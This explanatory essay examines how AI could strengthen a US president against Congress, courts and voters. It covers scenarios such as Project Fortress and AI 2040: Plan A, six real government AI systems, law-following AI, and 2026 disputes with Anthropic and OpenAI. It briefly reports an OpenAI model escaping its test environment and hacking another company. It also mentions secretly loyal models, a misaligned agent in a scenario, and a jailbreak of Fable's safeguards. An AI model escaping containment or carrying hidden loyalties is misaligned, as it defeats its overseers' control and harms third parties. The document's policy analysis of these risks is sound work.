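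The economic part of Hadshar's argument takes up a concern in the Forethought report that a government living on taxes from AI companies might neglect its citizens, as some oil states do. Norway has a great deal of oil and remains a democracy, perhaps because its institutions were already strong. But it may also be because Norway depends less on oil, which by her rough figures provides about 30 per cent of its revenue, compared with 70 per cent in the Gulf states and 90 per cent in Equatorial Guinea. Norway's example can't show which explanation is right, and the two suggest different futures for the United States, which has old institutions but might come to depend almost entirely on AI.

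The Project Fortress story differs from Rozenshtein's in who gains power. Rozenshtein's president controls the whole executive branch, whereas Hadshar's can't stop a merger. The two stories are compatible, since a president who relied on a cognitive proxy would be very vulnerable to the company that built it. But a law that helped in one story could do harm in the other. Hadshar says government oversight of AI companies might make a takeover by a company less likely and abuse by officials more likely.

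They also disagree about how good the AI has to be. Rozenshtein thinks today's tools, or those of the next few years, would be enough. Hadshar told 80,000 Hours that if AI stopped improving, she would expect only a moderate concentration of power, within the historical range. They are partly predicting different things, since a president can escape many checks long before human labour becomes worthless.

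Hadshar's story is weakest on politics. Neither Congress nor any court appears in Project Fortress, and the 2032 election isn't mentioned, so the story doesn't show how voters lose their influence. It also depends on most people getting advice from one of two companies. Hadshar accepts that strong commercial competition could keep good AI widely available and work against this outcome.

### Six systems already in use

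While Rozenshtein and Hadshar describe futures, Sania, Ziosi and Barez (2026), in *From Democracies to Autocracies*, studied six AI systems that governments or police forces have already used or tested. They asked which design and operating choices aid authoritarian practices, and whether those choices differ between democracies and dictatorships.

They chose the systems by four criteria. Each system had to have credible evidence that it used AI, fit an existing category of surveillance, predictive policing or information control, and have enough public information in English. The set also had to cover different kinds of political regime, judged by V-Dem and Freedom House ratings. They then compared the systems at ten stages, from the original idea through procurement and testing to oversight and current use.

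| System | Place and purpose | One of the problems reported |
|---|---|---|
| Flock Safety cameras | United States, reading licence plates | Police give vague reasons for searches, so audits achieve little |
| Live facial recognition vans | United Kingdom, finding suspects | Operators largely decide for themselves what use is proportionate |
| SlimmeCheck | Amsterdam, detecting welfare fraud | In tests it wrongly flagged non-Dutch applicants more often |
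| Lavender | Israel and Gaza, identifying military targets | Analysts reportedly spent 20 seconds checking a target, though the army says they verify each one |
| Integrated Joint Operations Platform | Xinjiang, China, policing | It targets Uyghurs with data from nearly every part of their lives |
| Sfera | Moscow, paying metro fares by face | Police used it to detain protesters |

Sania and colleagues had expected the features to differ significantly between regimes, but saw no clear pattern. Across the set they found merged databases, civilian systems that police or soldiers had taken over, gaps in regulation, too much trust in automated decisions, users who ignored the safeguards, and harm to minorities. The technology was not always advanced; the Chinese platform used sophisticated cameras to collect data but fairly simple rules to decide whom to detain.

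The American case fits Rozenshtein's theory badly because no president controls Flock Safety's camera network. Flock is a private company with cameras in more than 6,000 cities, and its customers include businesses and homeowners' associations as well as police. Sania and colleagues think the network escapes oversight partly because nobody is clearly in charge, and they describe informal sharing that lets federal agencies get around state laws on licence-plate data. A president could therefore benefit from the network even though the White House didn't build it and doesn't run it.

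The study shows that these features can appear in democracies, but it cannot show that AI made any country less democratic. Sania and colleagues selected only the kinds of systems that earlier work had linked to authoritarianism, so they cannot say how often ordinary government AI has these features. They did not compare places that had these systems with similar places that did not, and they left features that might protect democracy for later research. They warn against generalising from six cases and note that the systems differ greatly in scale and purpose.

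The case of SlimmeCheck suggests that political institutions may matter more than the list of shared features implies. It is the only system in the set that officials are confirmed to have scrapped. Amsterdam tested it, found that it performed worse than the existing process, and dropped it after audits for bias. One case proves little, but it is what you would expect if democracies build some of the same tools as dictatorships and are better at getting rid of them.

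### More efficient, and perhaps more democratic

A more capable executive is not inherently harmful, which O'Keefe and colleagues acknowledge as a serious objection to their own worry. Voters choose a president partly to get things done, and unelected officials can obstruct a lawful and popular programme as easily as an abusive one. Rozenshtein, who favours using AI in government, expects it to bring faster services and less bias. He also suggests that automated enforcement could satisfy the constitutional guarantee of equal protection better than human officers do, because it would treat identical violations the same way.

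The objection shows that a faster bureaucracy doesn't always weaken democracy. The narrower worry about unlawful orders remains, because a system built to obey every order will also carry out unlawful ones faster. As with military AI, much depends on whether developers can train the system to refuse such orders. Rozenshtein lists this among his possible solutions but says we still have to work out how to teach a model what following the law means.

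A second objection is that Congress and the courts can use AI too, and later proposals describe how. Congress has made a start. Will (2026) reports in *GAO to monitor government AI use, hire AI experts in coming years* that the Government Accountability Office, which audits the executive for Congress, has included monitoring the government's use of AI and hiring AI experts in its plan for 2027 to 2032.

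But better analysis helps only if auditors can get the documents. *Agencies largely stonewall GAO on audit of DOGE's data practices* (Bracken, 2026) reports that GAO spent 18 months examining how DOGE had handled government data. Four agencies gave it incomplete information and two did not engage with it at all, which would have hindered an AI auditor too. As a result, GAO could not be sure that the public's data had been safe.

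The objection from slow adoption has more evidence behind it. O'Keefe and colleagues concede that the government is famously slow to take up software and that the best AI has not yet transformed its work. Figures from the autumn of 2026 point both ways:

- The Small Business Administration still needed a board to govern its AI and a strategy for generative AI, according to its inspector general, as Bracken (2026), in *SBA gets another push to step up its AI game*, reported.
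- The Defense Department had counted 378 uses of AI by February, but GAO's *Artificial Intelligence* found that the office in charge of using it responsibly faced problems with staffing and collaboration.
- More than 70 per cent of staff at the government's personnel office already used large language models, according to Jamison (2026), in *OPM to Expand AI Use Following OneGov OpenAI Agreement*.
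- Nearly 200 AI agents were running on their own at the agency that supplies the armed forces, as Konkel (2026), in *‘Digital employees’ are coming to the Defense Logistics Agency*, reported.

These numbers measure how widely the government uses AI. They don't show that AI conveys the president's wishes or has replaced anyone who might refuse an order, and employees who use chatbots to draft letters can still leak them.

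Slow adoption would also give voters time. If the change takes ten years, at least one presidential election will take place during it, and a president who builds the system may hand it to an opponent. Hadshar, however, fears a long delay followed by a rush, in which agencies with little practice at vetting AI deploy a great deal of it under pressure from a rival country. DiNapoli's version largely doesn't depend on adoption across agencies, since a single model in the Oval Office could be useful long before every agency had its own.

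Ordinary politics may weaken the checks on the presidency before AI does. In June 2026 Trump ordered agencies to reclassify about 8,000 employees in supposedly policy-related jobs, which removed most of their civil service protections. Wagner (2026), in *Trump’s edict making 8,000 feds at-will employees draws swift outcry*, reports that the agencies had one week to do it. Even without AI, officials who can be fired at any time have good reason not to object. The courts have resisted part of this effort. In October Judge Jesse Furman rejected the administration's claim that a president may ignore the civil service law when firing career staff, saying it would "unsettle the very equilibrium of this nation's constitutional system", according to Wagner (2026), in *Judge*.

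### When efficient government becomes backsliding

To show backsliding, a scenario has to name a check on the president that used to work and show it failing. It isn't enough for the president's lawful orders to take effect in a week instead of a year, because that only makes the president more effective.

The visa order could leave the courts stronger or weaker. In one continuation, the judge blocks it and the department's AI withdraws all 400,000 notices by the evening, restores work permits and writes to the employers. AI then speeds up the remedy as well as the harm, which arguably leaves the court stronger. In another, the administration obeys the ruling but issues a slightly different order the same night, and does so again each time it loses. The courts never catch up, even though the administration never defies a judge. That would be backsliding, but it would be hard to explain to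 people waiting for an open breach of the law.

The writer would also have to separate the effect of AI from that of the president's other powers. If 400 frightened officers would have sent the notices anyway, the AI is incidental to a plot about the civil service. A fair test is to give the same president a human staff with the same job protections and see how much of the order they carry out.

Elections make this kind of scenario harder to write than a coup, because a president who builds an obedient government and then loses must hand it to the winner, who can reverse the changes just as quickly. A scenario in which elections no longer matter needs a reason why this doesn't happen. The incumbent might use the government to tilt the vote, or the winner might keep the new powers. In the second case, voters could still change who governs but could no longer rely on Congress or the courts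 to restrain that person between elections.

By these standards, Project Fortress is about power concentration and only doubtfully about backsliding, because company executives do most of the damage and officials mostly fail to notice. A short scene in Rozenshtein's lecture is closer to backsliding. In 2027 Congress is investigating a president, and courts have ruled some of the president's actions unconstitutional. The White House responds with an AI system that floods social media with messages tailored to each kind of voter and persuades the platforms to bury news of the hearings. A parent in Ohio sees invented crime statistics, while the law student next door reads about partisan witch hunts. Here an officeholder is clearly using AI against two checks at once. But the scene ends before anyone votes, so it doesn't show whether the messages changed people's minds.

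## Scenarios and proposals that spread control of AI

If AI can make the whole executive branch obey one person, a great deal depends on who that person is, and some writers want to remove this dependence. Jordan Fisher's *Liberty by Design* recommends assuming that Americans will one day elect a would-be tyrant, and designing institutions now that would survive it. This recommendation doesn't depend on a low opinion of the current president. LawAI describes presidential power growing under presidents of both parties since Gerald Ford, and thinks technology has always been part of the reason. Lincoln, the first "wired president", used the telegraph to centralise military command during the Civil War.

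These proposals would give several companies, branches of government or countries enough of the most powerful AI to stop any one of the others, rather than rely on someone trustworthy to control it. The arrangement would be hard to enforce when a president objects to it.

### What Plan A proposes

*AI 2040: Plan A* is the most detailed scenario of this kind. The AI Futures Project says that *AI 2027* predicted either extinction or an irreversible concentration of power, and it recommends Plan A as an alternative. The team thinks that even if alignment were solved, a tiny group or one person would control the world's only superintelligences for some months. The team does not expect governments to adopt Plan A, but it predicts that the later events in the story would follow if they did.

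In the story, AI companies are on course to build superintelligence in 2030. The United States and China agree in 2029 to stop racing, and superintelligence arrives in 2040. Rodriguez and Cox (2026), introducing an interview with Daniel Kokotajlo, describe four principles behind the deal:

- Governments buy time by preventing AI systems from rapidly improving their own successors.
- Companies publish their AI research, including how they train their models, while customers' conversations stay private.
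- Other companies and countries catch up, until dozens of companies are at the frontier.
- Governments can undo the growth in computing power if the deal collapses, so that nobody restarts the race with far more chips than before.

Plan A relies mainly on publication and competition to prevent concentration of power. If outsiders can see exactly which values a company trains into its models, a secret loyalty becomes much harder to hide. Kokotajlo compares this disclosure to the ingredient label on food. If dozens of companies sell equally good AI, no chief executive or president can keep the best AI political adviser from everyone else. Each party could buy its own AI under Plan A, whereas in *AI 2027* an Oversight Committee has to decide whether both parties can use its AI in the 2028 campaign.

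Under the deal, each country regulates its own companies and the others check that it is doing so, with no world regulator. In the mid-2030s the countries pause AI development when systems are about as capable as the best human experts, and use those systems to work on alignment. The team puts the chance of anything like this happening at 5 to 20 per cent.

### What Plan A needs from Washington

In Plan A, the president has to give up an American lead, let Chinese inspectors into American data centres and make some of the world's richest companies publish their secrets. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026) acknowledges that America is wise "by narrative fiat", with a "wise statesman president", while other countries behave naturally and try to thwart America when it suits them. Its author contributed some of the writing to Plan A but speaks independently of the team. Kokotajlo told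 Lawfare that the scenario "just sort of assumes the government does what we recommend". Semafor wrote that the plan reads a bit like a fairy tale in which leaders set aside politics, personal interest and greed.

The plan therefore explicitly assumes the president's cooperation. The team also describes alternatives in which the president chooses differently, including Plan D, in which the United States keeps racing. The plan does not specify who wins the 2028 election. AI dominates the campaign, and the winner carries out the policy they defended in the debates. The plan therefore does not depend on which party wins, though it requires an unusual degree of trust in campaign promises.

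One reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement asked why the government would not take over the AI companies, and thought the campaign could make a takeover more likely. A takeover is a simpler promise for a candidate to make to frightened voters than a verification regime. A government takeover would give a single actor the control of AI that Plan A tries to spread among dozens.

Congress plays a small part at first, passing an AI Transparency Act in 2027 and some other modest reforms, which Kokotajlo says do not seriously change the situation. It would have to do much more later. The scenario's citizens' dividend, an annual payment to everyone, begins in 2033 at $25,000, and a president cannot spend that money without an appropriation. Congress would also have to give someone clear authority to compel companies to publish their research.

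The courts would then have to uphold that authority. In *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984), the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can be property under the Constitution, so the government may have to pay when it takes them. A company whose value rests on its training methods would have a strong reason to sue. Friedman raises a broader objection in *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*. He argues that Plan A gives America something like China's command over industry while making China almost as open to audit as America. He adds that outside evaluators could make up for a regulator's lack of expertise but can't supply legal authority or procedures for settling disputes.

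Kokotajlo now partly agrees that the order of events was wrong. He told Lawfare that he possibly regretted having nothing important happen before the deal with China, because serious domestic regulation would probably be easier to get and would make the deal more likely. That seems right politically, but regulating first also makes the plan depend on Congress earlier, before a foreign agreement has given legislators a reason to act.

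In *Plan A*, a post that suggests further research, Larsen (2026) says the scenario discusses American governance only briefly and that the team is especially uncertain about it. Larsen asks for a design for an AI regulator that "won't get captured", but does not say who might capture it. The concern is usually with regulated companies, which the post expects to apply enormous economic pressure, but a president could also capture the agency by filling it with loyalists. The AI Futures Project would like others to explore reforms ranging from easier hiring of technical staff to constitutional amendments that restructure the government.

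### When an administration breaks the deal

A deal signed in 2029 has to survive the presidential elections of 2032 and 2036. Astral Codex Ten expects such agreements to decay, as two earlier ones did. New START, the nuclear arms treaty with Russia, lapsed in 2026 after Russia's war in Ukraine had soured relations, and the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran barely lasted two years. President Obama had made the Iranian agreement without the Senate's consent, so his successor was able to abandon it alone. If a president signed Plan A without the Senate's consent, the next president could abandon it too.

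The team proposes making it unrewarding to cheat on the deal. According to 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, each side could hold kill switches for the data centres the other has built since the deal. Alternatively, each could build its new data centres in third countries, the United States in Mongolia and China in Canada, where the rival could destroy them without killing anyone or starting a world war. An American president who restarted the race would lose the new chips, putting the country roughly back where it was in 2029.

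Larsen reports an objection from Tom Davidson of Forethought that Plan A accumulates "dry tinder". The world keeps building chips that rules bar from the most dangerous research, and if the rules fail, companies or governments can quickly redirect the chips to it. The team estimates that a tenfold cut in research computing makes an intelligence explosion about six times slower. If the reverse also holds, a year of progress would take two months with ten times as many chips, and Congress and the courts would have that much less time to react. Larsen suggests a variant that limits the chips themselves, which would also be easier to enforce.

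The threat of mutual destruction protects each country from the other, but it does much less to protect Americans from a president who abides by the deal and abuses power at home. In 2035, for example, a president could order federal agencies to use expert-level AI to search opponents' tax records, licences and contracts for grounds to prosecute them. The transparency rules would keep these requests private because the agencies are customers. Chinese inspectors would have nothing to report, since nobody would have trained a forbidden model or hidden chips, and Beijing would have little reason to destroy data centres over an abuse of power inside the United States.

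Opponents would be better off than in *AI 2027*, because they could hire equally capable AI to defend them. But only the government would have the records and the power to prosecute. Plan A spreads AI development widely but leaves the president in charge of the American half of a very large inspection system. That system tracks the location of nearly every advanced chip and later includes special economic zones where all parties monitor AI-driven industry.

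By 2036 or 2037, only 8 per cent of Americans have paid work, so the government could neglect its citizens much as some oil states do. Plan A protects their income with the dividend, which Astral Codex Ten says reaches $1.6 million a person in 2035, adjusted for extreme falls in prices. But nearly everyone would then live on a payment that politicians control. A president might threaten to withhold it from some group, whose members could not strike in response.

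The scenario's protection against a coup comes at its end, around 2040. Once researchers are very sure they have aligned the AIs, governments give the AIs what Astral Codex Ten calls the "sovereignty layer", which includes control of nuclear weapons. Humans still make policy, but if someone attempts a coup and tries to launch the missiles, the AI refuses. *Plan A by AI 2040*, a review, finds that the scenario makes the handover sound likely to go well, but that the scenario's team seems careful not to call it wise.

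The AIs are supposed to leave existing leaders in charge of policy, whether an American president or China's paramount leader. They would therefore protect whatever government each country had by then. If American presidents had already spent the 2030s weakening the courts and Congress, a handover in 2040 might preserve the result. The deal with China could still proceed as written and superintelligence could still arrive on schedule, because almost nothing in the international plot depends on America remaining a democracy. But the hopeful ending requires elections that can still remove a president through the 2030s, and a deal between governments cannot secure those.

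### Rules, audits and shared access

In their Forethought report, Davidson and colleagues also propose safeguards against an AI-enabled coup. These apply with or without an international deal.

| Safeguard | Who could enforce it against a president | Where it is weak |
|---|---|---|
| Rules for legitimate use, such as a ban on using government AI for partisan ends or letting one person direct enough military AI for a coup | Congress through laws and budgets, and judges when someone sues | The president's own lawyers interpret the rules first, often in secret |
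| Audits that look for secret loyalties | Outside testers with a legal right to see training data | A president can demand loyalty openly, so there may be no secret to find |
| Shared access for legislators, courts, rival companies and other independent bodies | Anyone who already has the AI and is willing to use it | Each additional user might misuse or leak it |

Audits are therefore better suited to stopping the head of an AI company than to stopping a president. If a president ordered the armed forces to buy AI that obeys the White House above the law, the AI would pass an honest audit because its loyalty would match the contract. Rules about legitimate use would have to forbid that loyalty before auditors could treat it as a violation.

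The report also recommends that armed forces buy AI from several suppliers. Suppose four companies each supply a quarter of an army's autonomous weapons. If one company has built a secret loyalty into its weapons, the other three companies' weapons can fight back, provided they have been trained to defend the elected government. But if all four companies have trained their weapons to obey the president without exception, having four suppliers gives no protection against the president.

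A president can veto a law that would impose these safeguards, and Congress needs a two-thirds vote in both houses to override a veto, so the safeguards are most likely to pass before a president has a reason to resist them. Davidson and colleagues hope that even powerful leaders will agree to them early, because none can yet be sure who will control the strongest AI. A president who fears the other party's next candidate might sign rules that bind them both. This incentive weakens each year as leaders get a better idea of whether they are likely to control that AI, and it is much weaker for a president who doesn't intend to give up power.

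### AI trained to follow the law

Another group of lawyers has proposed that developers train AI agents to refuse orders that would break the law, an approach they call law-following AI. The group includes Cullen O'Keefe, who co-wrote LawAI's agenda on government AI.

Law-following AI would restore some of the check on illegal orders that is lost when automation replaces officials. A president could dismiss an official who refused to help with an illegal search and appoint a more compliant one. With law-following AI, every copy of the model in every agency would refuse at once, and the president would have to find another model to replace them.

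The visa order is legally doubtful but not flagrantly illegal, so an AI that refuses only flagrantly illegal orders would send all 400,000 notices. An AI that refuses any order it thinks is probably unlawful would stop them, but presidents of both parties often test the limits of a statute, and it would also block some policies that judges would have upheld. A sensible compromise is for the AI to proceed with orders that a court can easily reverse, but wait for a judge when an order is legally doubtful and its harm would be hard to undo, which would in effect restore the delay that human staff used to provide.

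Somebody also has to decide whose interpretation of the law the AI follows. The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel issues opinions that executive agencies normally treat as binding. If the AI follows those opinions too, a president can ask the office to declare an order lawful, and the AI will obey. If the AI follows its own judgment, a private company's model can block an elected president's orders. Training it to follow court rulings above the executive's opinions would avoid the worst of both problems, but would leave it without guidance on the many questions that no court has answered.

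Neither version does much to prevent executive aggrandizement when each step is legal. An AI that followed the law would have processed the paperwork for Turkey's removal of judges in 2014. Law-following AI is therefore a better defence against a self-coup than against a leader with a reliable legislative majority.

Congress and the courts would be the main enforcers of the safeguard. Congress could refuse to fund any government AI that lacked it, and judges could hear complaints from people harmed by an unlawful system. Developers would have to refuse officials' demands to remove the training. A president who resisted the safeguard could look for a more compliant supplier or have the government train its own model.

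### AI for legislators and judges

Fisher's *Liberty by Design* warns that many checks on power are "implicit guardrails", which depend on human staff and will disappear if AI replaces that staff. Fisher argues that automating the military and the executive branch without upgrading checks and balances might give leaders so much power that Americans would never be free again. He still wants the executive to adopt AI, because he thinks that regulating AI without adopting it would cede the race to China. His proposed upgrade to checks and balances includes AI that legislators and judges could use to oversee the executive.

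If a president loses in court and issues a slightly different order the same night, a judge could use AI to compare the new order with the ruling within minutes and flag whatever the administration had only reworded. A congressional committee could use AI to read every contract and regulation as soon as an agency produced it. Legislators now can't look at most of what the executive branch does, and they often learn of problems from newspapers.

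Congress and the courts run their own offices, so they could adopt these tools without an agency's permission. Using them against a president who resists is harder. Even the best AI auditor can't read documents that an agency refuses to hand over, a problem federal auditors faced when they examined DOGE. When a witness defies a congressional subpoena, the House or Senate can refer the case for prosecution, but the Justice Department decides whether to prosecute. That department also employs the marshals who enforce court orders. Better information does not give either branch officers of its own to enforce subpoenas or court orders, but it lets Congress and judges notice defiance sooner and may persuade voters or wavering legislators to act.

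Party loyalty is another obstacle, because a committee whose majority supports the president may decline to investigate whatever its AI finds. This would matter less if every member of Congress had full use of the system, since the minority could then search agencies' public records with it and publish the results. Judges would face a different risk if they relied on the same supplier as the White House, because a subtle bias in one model could affect both sides of a case. Plan A's many competing companies would help, because a court could check one model's work with another's.

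Law-following AI and oversight AI compensate for each other's weaknesses. Law-following AI can refuse an unlawful order before anyone is hurt, but it may misjudge the law. Legislators and judges can correct that judgment in public, though usually after the fact. If a government adopted only one of the two, a determined president could get around it more easily.

### How widely to spread control

OpenAI's small Strategic Futures team is working on the larger problem, and it started a blog on 20 August 2026. In *Introducing Intelligence Age*, Dean Ball (2026) posed a single question for the blog: "how should free society be restructured to preserve individual rights and agency" while accommodating transformative AI? Ball writes for himself, not for the company.

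Like Davidson and colleagues, Ball worries that AI could free rulers from needing other people's cooperation. He uses James Madison's phrase "parchment barriers" for written limits that nothing stronger supports. He thinks the problem is deeper than current partisan politics, and he does not discuss any particular president.

Ball does not conclude that everyone should have unrestricted access to the strongest AI. He writes that the Founders set powers against one another rather than trying to divide power as finely as possible. A world where any malicious person could easily harm thousands or millions of people would also lack the right balance. He cites the incident in which an OpenAI model escaped its test environment and hacked another company, Hugging Face, as evidence that some risks do not come from malicious people, and decentralising AI would not remove those risks.

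The danger is greatest with biological weapons. 80,000 Hours reports that Kokotajlo thinks society can mostly manage misuse by small groups, but that attackers with bioweapons may have an advantage over defenders. Plan A therefore keeps the most dangerous AI in monitored data centres and protects model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model, from theft. These measures may not work indefinitely, because Astral Codex Ten notes that better chips and algorithms will eventually let people train dangerous AI on ordinary academic hardware. It adds that stopping this entirely could require "authoritarian-seeming interventions". A plan to spread power might then give presidents a reason to search laboratories and homes.

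Ball's principles contain a version of this conflict. He wants people to be able to use AI anonymously in many settings, but he also wants high-stakes actions by AI, those that affect bystanders' safety or property, to be traceable to a responsible human or organisation. A register linking AI agents to their owners would help to catch a terrorist, but it would also help a president find out which lawyers, journalists and campaigners were using AI against the government. Ball says that any such mechanism must have privacy at its core, but he does not say in his essay who would hold the records or what would stop a president from demanding them.

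One partial solution is to restrict some AI abilities more tightly than others. Pathogen designs can be strictly controlled with little harm to democracy, since nobody needs them to run a campaign or challenge an order in court. Legal analysis, auditing and political advice are much less dangerous to share widely, and they are the abilities a president's opponents would need most. Some abilities will be hard to classify. Hacking tools, for example, can be used to expose government wrongdoing or to shut down a hospital. If the government alone decides which abilities are too dangerous to share, a president could restrict the tools most useful to the opposition.

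## How much control a president has over AI companies

The Trump administration already helps decide when the strongest American AI models reach the public, under rules it has not published. Conner (2026) wrote in *The Many Open Questions*, published by Lawfare in October, that outsiders still did not know which models the administration's framework for reviewing new models covers, who has access to the framework, or whether it stops companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

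Scenario writers disagree about who would prevail if the White House and an AI company wanted different things. Aschenbrenner expected the labs to join a government project more or less willingly. In *AI 2027*, the President moves rival companies' computing power to OpenBrain without facing a lawsuit. In Kastner's story, however, a chief executive ends up making the President's decisions.

The events of 2026 are the first good evidence of how much control a president has over AI companies. The government usually got what it asked for, often within days and never through a new law. But Anthropic sued the Pentagon and won part of its case. A phone call conveying the AI industry's worries also led Trump to postpone an executive order three hours before he was due to sign it.

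### Powers borrowed from other laws

No statute gives a president general authority to license AI models. An administration that wants to control them has to use powers Congress granted for other purposes or ask companies to cooperate voluntarily.

| Tool | What it permits | What review it faces |
|---|---|---|
| Defense Production Act | Making companies accept defence contracts, and directing scarce supplies to them | Companies can sue, and nobody knows how far judges would let it stretch |
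| Export controls | Requiring a licence, at once and by private letter, before foreigners get a technology | No public comment, and only narrow grounds for a lawsuit |
| Procurement and supply-chain designations | Refusing to buy a product, and keeping contractors from using it in government work | Courts can strike down a designation, but rarely make the government buy anything |
| Agency investigations | Demanding documents and testimony | The agency needs a court order if the company refuses |
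| Informal requests | Asking a company to delay or limit a release | None, unless the company claims that officials coerced it |

Scenario writers rely most on the Defense Production Act to give the president control of computing power. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* cautions that the feasibility of this is contested, especially without approval from Congress or the courts. In 1952 the Supreme Court ruled that President Harry Truman could not seize the country's steel mills during the Korean War without authority from Congress. The act was already in force, but the government conceded that the seizure did not rest on it. A president who wanted to close several companies' AI projects would have to persuade judges that the act grants more power than Truman's lawyers thought it did.

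Export controls work faster because a 2018 law lets the Commerce Department send a company an "is informed" letter that imposes a licence requirement immediately. According to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”*, the department has used these private letters fairly regularly to restrict sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. The 2018 law also exempts such decisions from most of the Administrative Procedure Act, under which companies usually challenge agencies. A company can still argue that Commerce exceeded its powers or violated the Constitution, but those cases are harder to win.

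An investigation gives an agency information and can bring a company large legal bills and bad publicity. But to change what the company does, the agency has to reach a settlement or prove a violation. An informal request needs no legal authority and produces no order for a judge to review. To challenge such a request as coercion, a company would have to sue officials whose goodwill it might need for its next release.

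### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Anthropic signed a $200 million contract with the Pentagon in July 2025. Press Rundown's *U.S. appeals court upholds Pentagon’s supply chain risk designation of Anthropic* (2026) reports that the two sides then failed to agree on how the military could use Claude, the company's AI. Anthropic wanted assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for fully autonomous weapons or domestic mass surveillance, while the Pentagon wanted access for all lawful purposes.

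Those two uses are central to the scenarios about coups. "All lawful purposes" is a weaker limit than it sounds, because the department's own lawyers would be the first to decide what was lawful, and outsiders would seldom learn what they decided.

Early in 2026 the Pentagon declared Anthropic a supply-chain risk, which restricted the military's use of Claude and contractors' use of it in Pentagon work. The government usually reserves that label for foreign adversaries, according to the Atlantic Council's *The Fable 5 shutdown and the troubling precedent it sets*. The day after the designation, OpenAI signed a contract to supply AI for classified systems, according to Conner's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System*, from the Center for American Progress. The Pentagon could not make Anthropic accept its terms, but it didn't need to once a competitor was willing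 to sign.

Anthropic sued in two courts because the department had relied on two separate legal designations. In late August a federal judge in California struck one down, finding that Anthropic's products posed no meaningful threat to national security and calling the designation "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’*). On 25 September an appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one, Press Rundown reports. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon had sufficient grounds to consider keeping Claude in its systems a national security risk. Anthropic said it disagreed and was considering further review.

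The two rulings are formally compatible because they concern different laws. In practice, a president can lose under one statute and still get much of the same result under another. Even if the company had won completely, the Pentagon could still have declined to buy from it because it disliked the company's terms.

This is still more judicial review than most of the scenarios contain, but the rulings came roughly six and seven months after the designation. In *AI 2027*, only about two months pass between the discovery that Agent-4 is misaligned and the merger of the American AI projects. Judges can issue temporary orders much faster than that, so the courts could matter in such a crisis, but they would have to act before hearing most of the evidence.

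### A voluntary framework and a phone call

The government was testing AI models well before 2026. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) and its predecessor have had agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic since 2024, and Google, Microsoft and xAI joined in May 2026. Lawfare reports that CAISI had by then completed more than 40 assessments, including some of unreleased models.

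Trump planned to sign an order on 21 May that would add a formal framework for reviewing AI models before release. According to *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026), David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, phoned the president that morning. He reportedly passed on industry worries that voluntary review would turn into licensing and give China the lead. The White House cancelled the ceremony while some company executives were already flying to it.

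Trump signed a version of the order on 2 June as *Executive Order 14409* (2026). Frazier and Rozenshtein discuss the May draft's 90-day window for review before release. According to the law firm Jones Walker, the signed order gives the government up to 30 days with a model before the company releases it to other trusted partners. The National Security Agency (NSA), which makes and breaks codes for the government, uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". The order explicitly does not authorise a mandatory licence.

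The episode is the best evidence from 2026 that the AI industry can influence a president, but that evidence is modest. Opponents of review delayed the order by twelve days and apparently won a shorter window, but they did not stop it. Steve Bannon and more than 60 other Trump supporters had pushed in the other direction, urging mandatory testing. The episode is much closer to ordinary lobbying than to the scenarios of Kastner's chief executive or Hadshar's Project Fortress.

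### The withdrawal of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

At 5:21 p.m. on 12 June, ten days after the order, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using its two newest models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The ban covered foreigners living in the United States and Anthropic's foreign employees. The Atlantic Council says the company reportedly had as little as ninety minutes to comply. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone that evening.

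The two sides gave different reasons. Sacks said that a trusted partner, reportedly Amazon, had found a way past Fable's safeguards that could help someone build a working cyber weapon, and that Anthropic had refused to fix the problem or withdraw the model. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026) said the technique had revealed only a few minor, known vulnerabilities that other public models could also find. More than a hundred cybersecurity leaders made the same point in an open letter. Commerce gave no details in its letter and has not published its evidence, so the public can't tell whether the danger was as serious as Sacks said.

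It is also unclear whether Commerce had the power to do this. American law treats the release of controlled technology to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's home country. In *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, Rozenshtein (2026) considers the legal basis at least plausible on its face, which he does not say of the Pentagon's designation. But he notes that export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of American software. In January the House of Representatives passed a bill to extend them to remote access, which suggests its supporters thought existing law was inadequate.

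The Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* is more sceptical. Someone who types a question into Fable receives an answer but never sees the model's weights or code, so it is hard to say that Anthropic has "released" the technology. Commerce could reply that a rival can copy a model by collecting enough of its answers. But the export rules do not treat sharing a compiled program with a foreigner in the United States as an export, even though a skilled engineer can reconstruct the source code from it. Commerce also cited a rule about military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China, but applied its order to every foreigner in the world.

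The company Legion Legaltech challenged the order in court on 23 June. Commerce lifted the controls a week later, which left a judge little time to rule on the challenge. Anthropic announced on 30 June that access would begin to return the next day (reproduced in Willison, 2026). Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity and coordinate with the government on future models. Mythos 5 returned only for approved American organisations.

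Anthropic published *2028* during its dispute with the Pentagon, four weeks before the Commerce letter. It had therefore experienced presidential pressure directly when it chose to leave that subject out of the essay.

*Big AI*, by the Centre for Future Generations, was more accurate. Its plot works only if no judge suspends the president's order, and no judge did so for nineteen days in June.

### The limited release of GPT-5.6

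OpenAI intended to offer its new model, GPT-5.6, to everyone on 26 June. Quartz (2026) reports that two White House offices asked it to wait while the government tested the model, and that about 20 partners got access at first. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, told staff that the government was approving access "customer by customer". The company had expected a staggered launch but not such severe restrictions, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). The administration had approved a broad release by 8 July.

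OpenAI complied but wrote that it didn't want "this kind of government access process" to become the long-term default. It may have complied partly because it had seen what happened to Anthropic and was afraid to refuse. But *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026) cites a source who told Axios that OpenAI had been working with the administration on the release since before the order against Anthropic. It is hard to tell whether a company is cooperating willingly when it knows that the official asking can also compel it.

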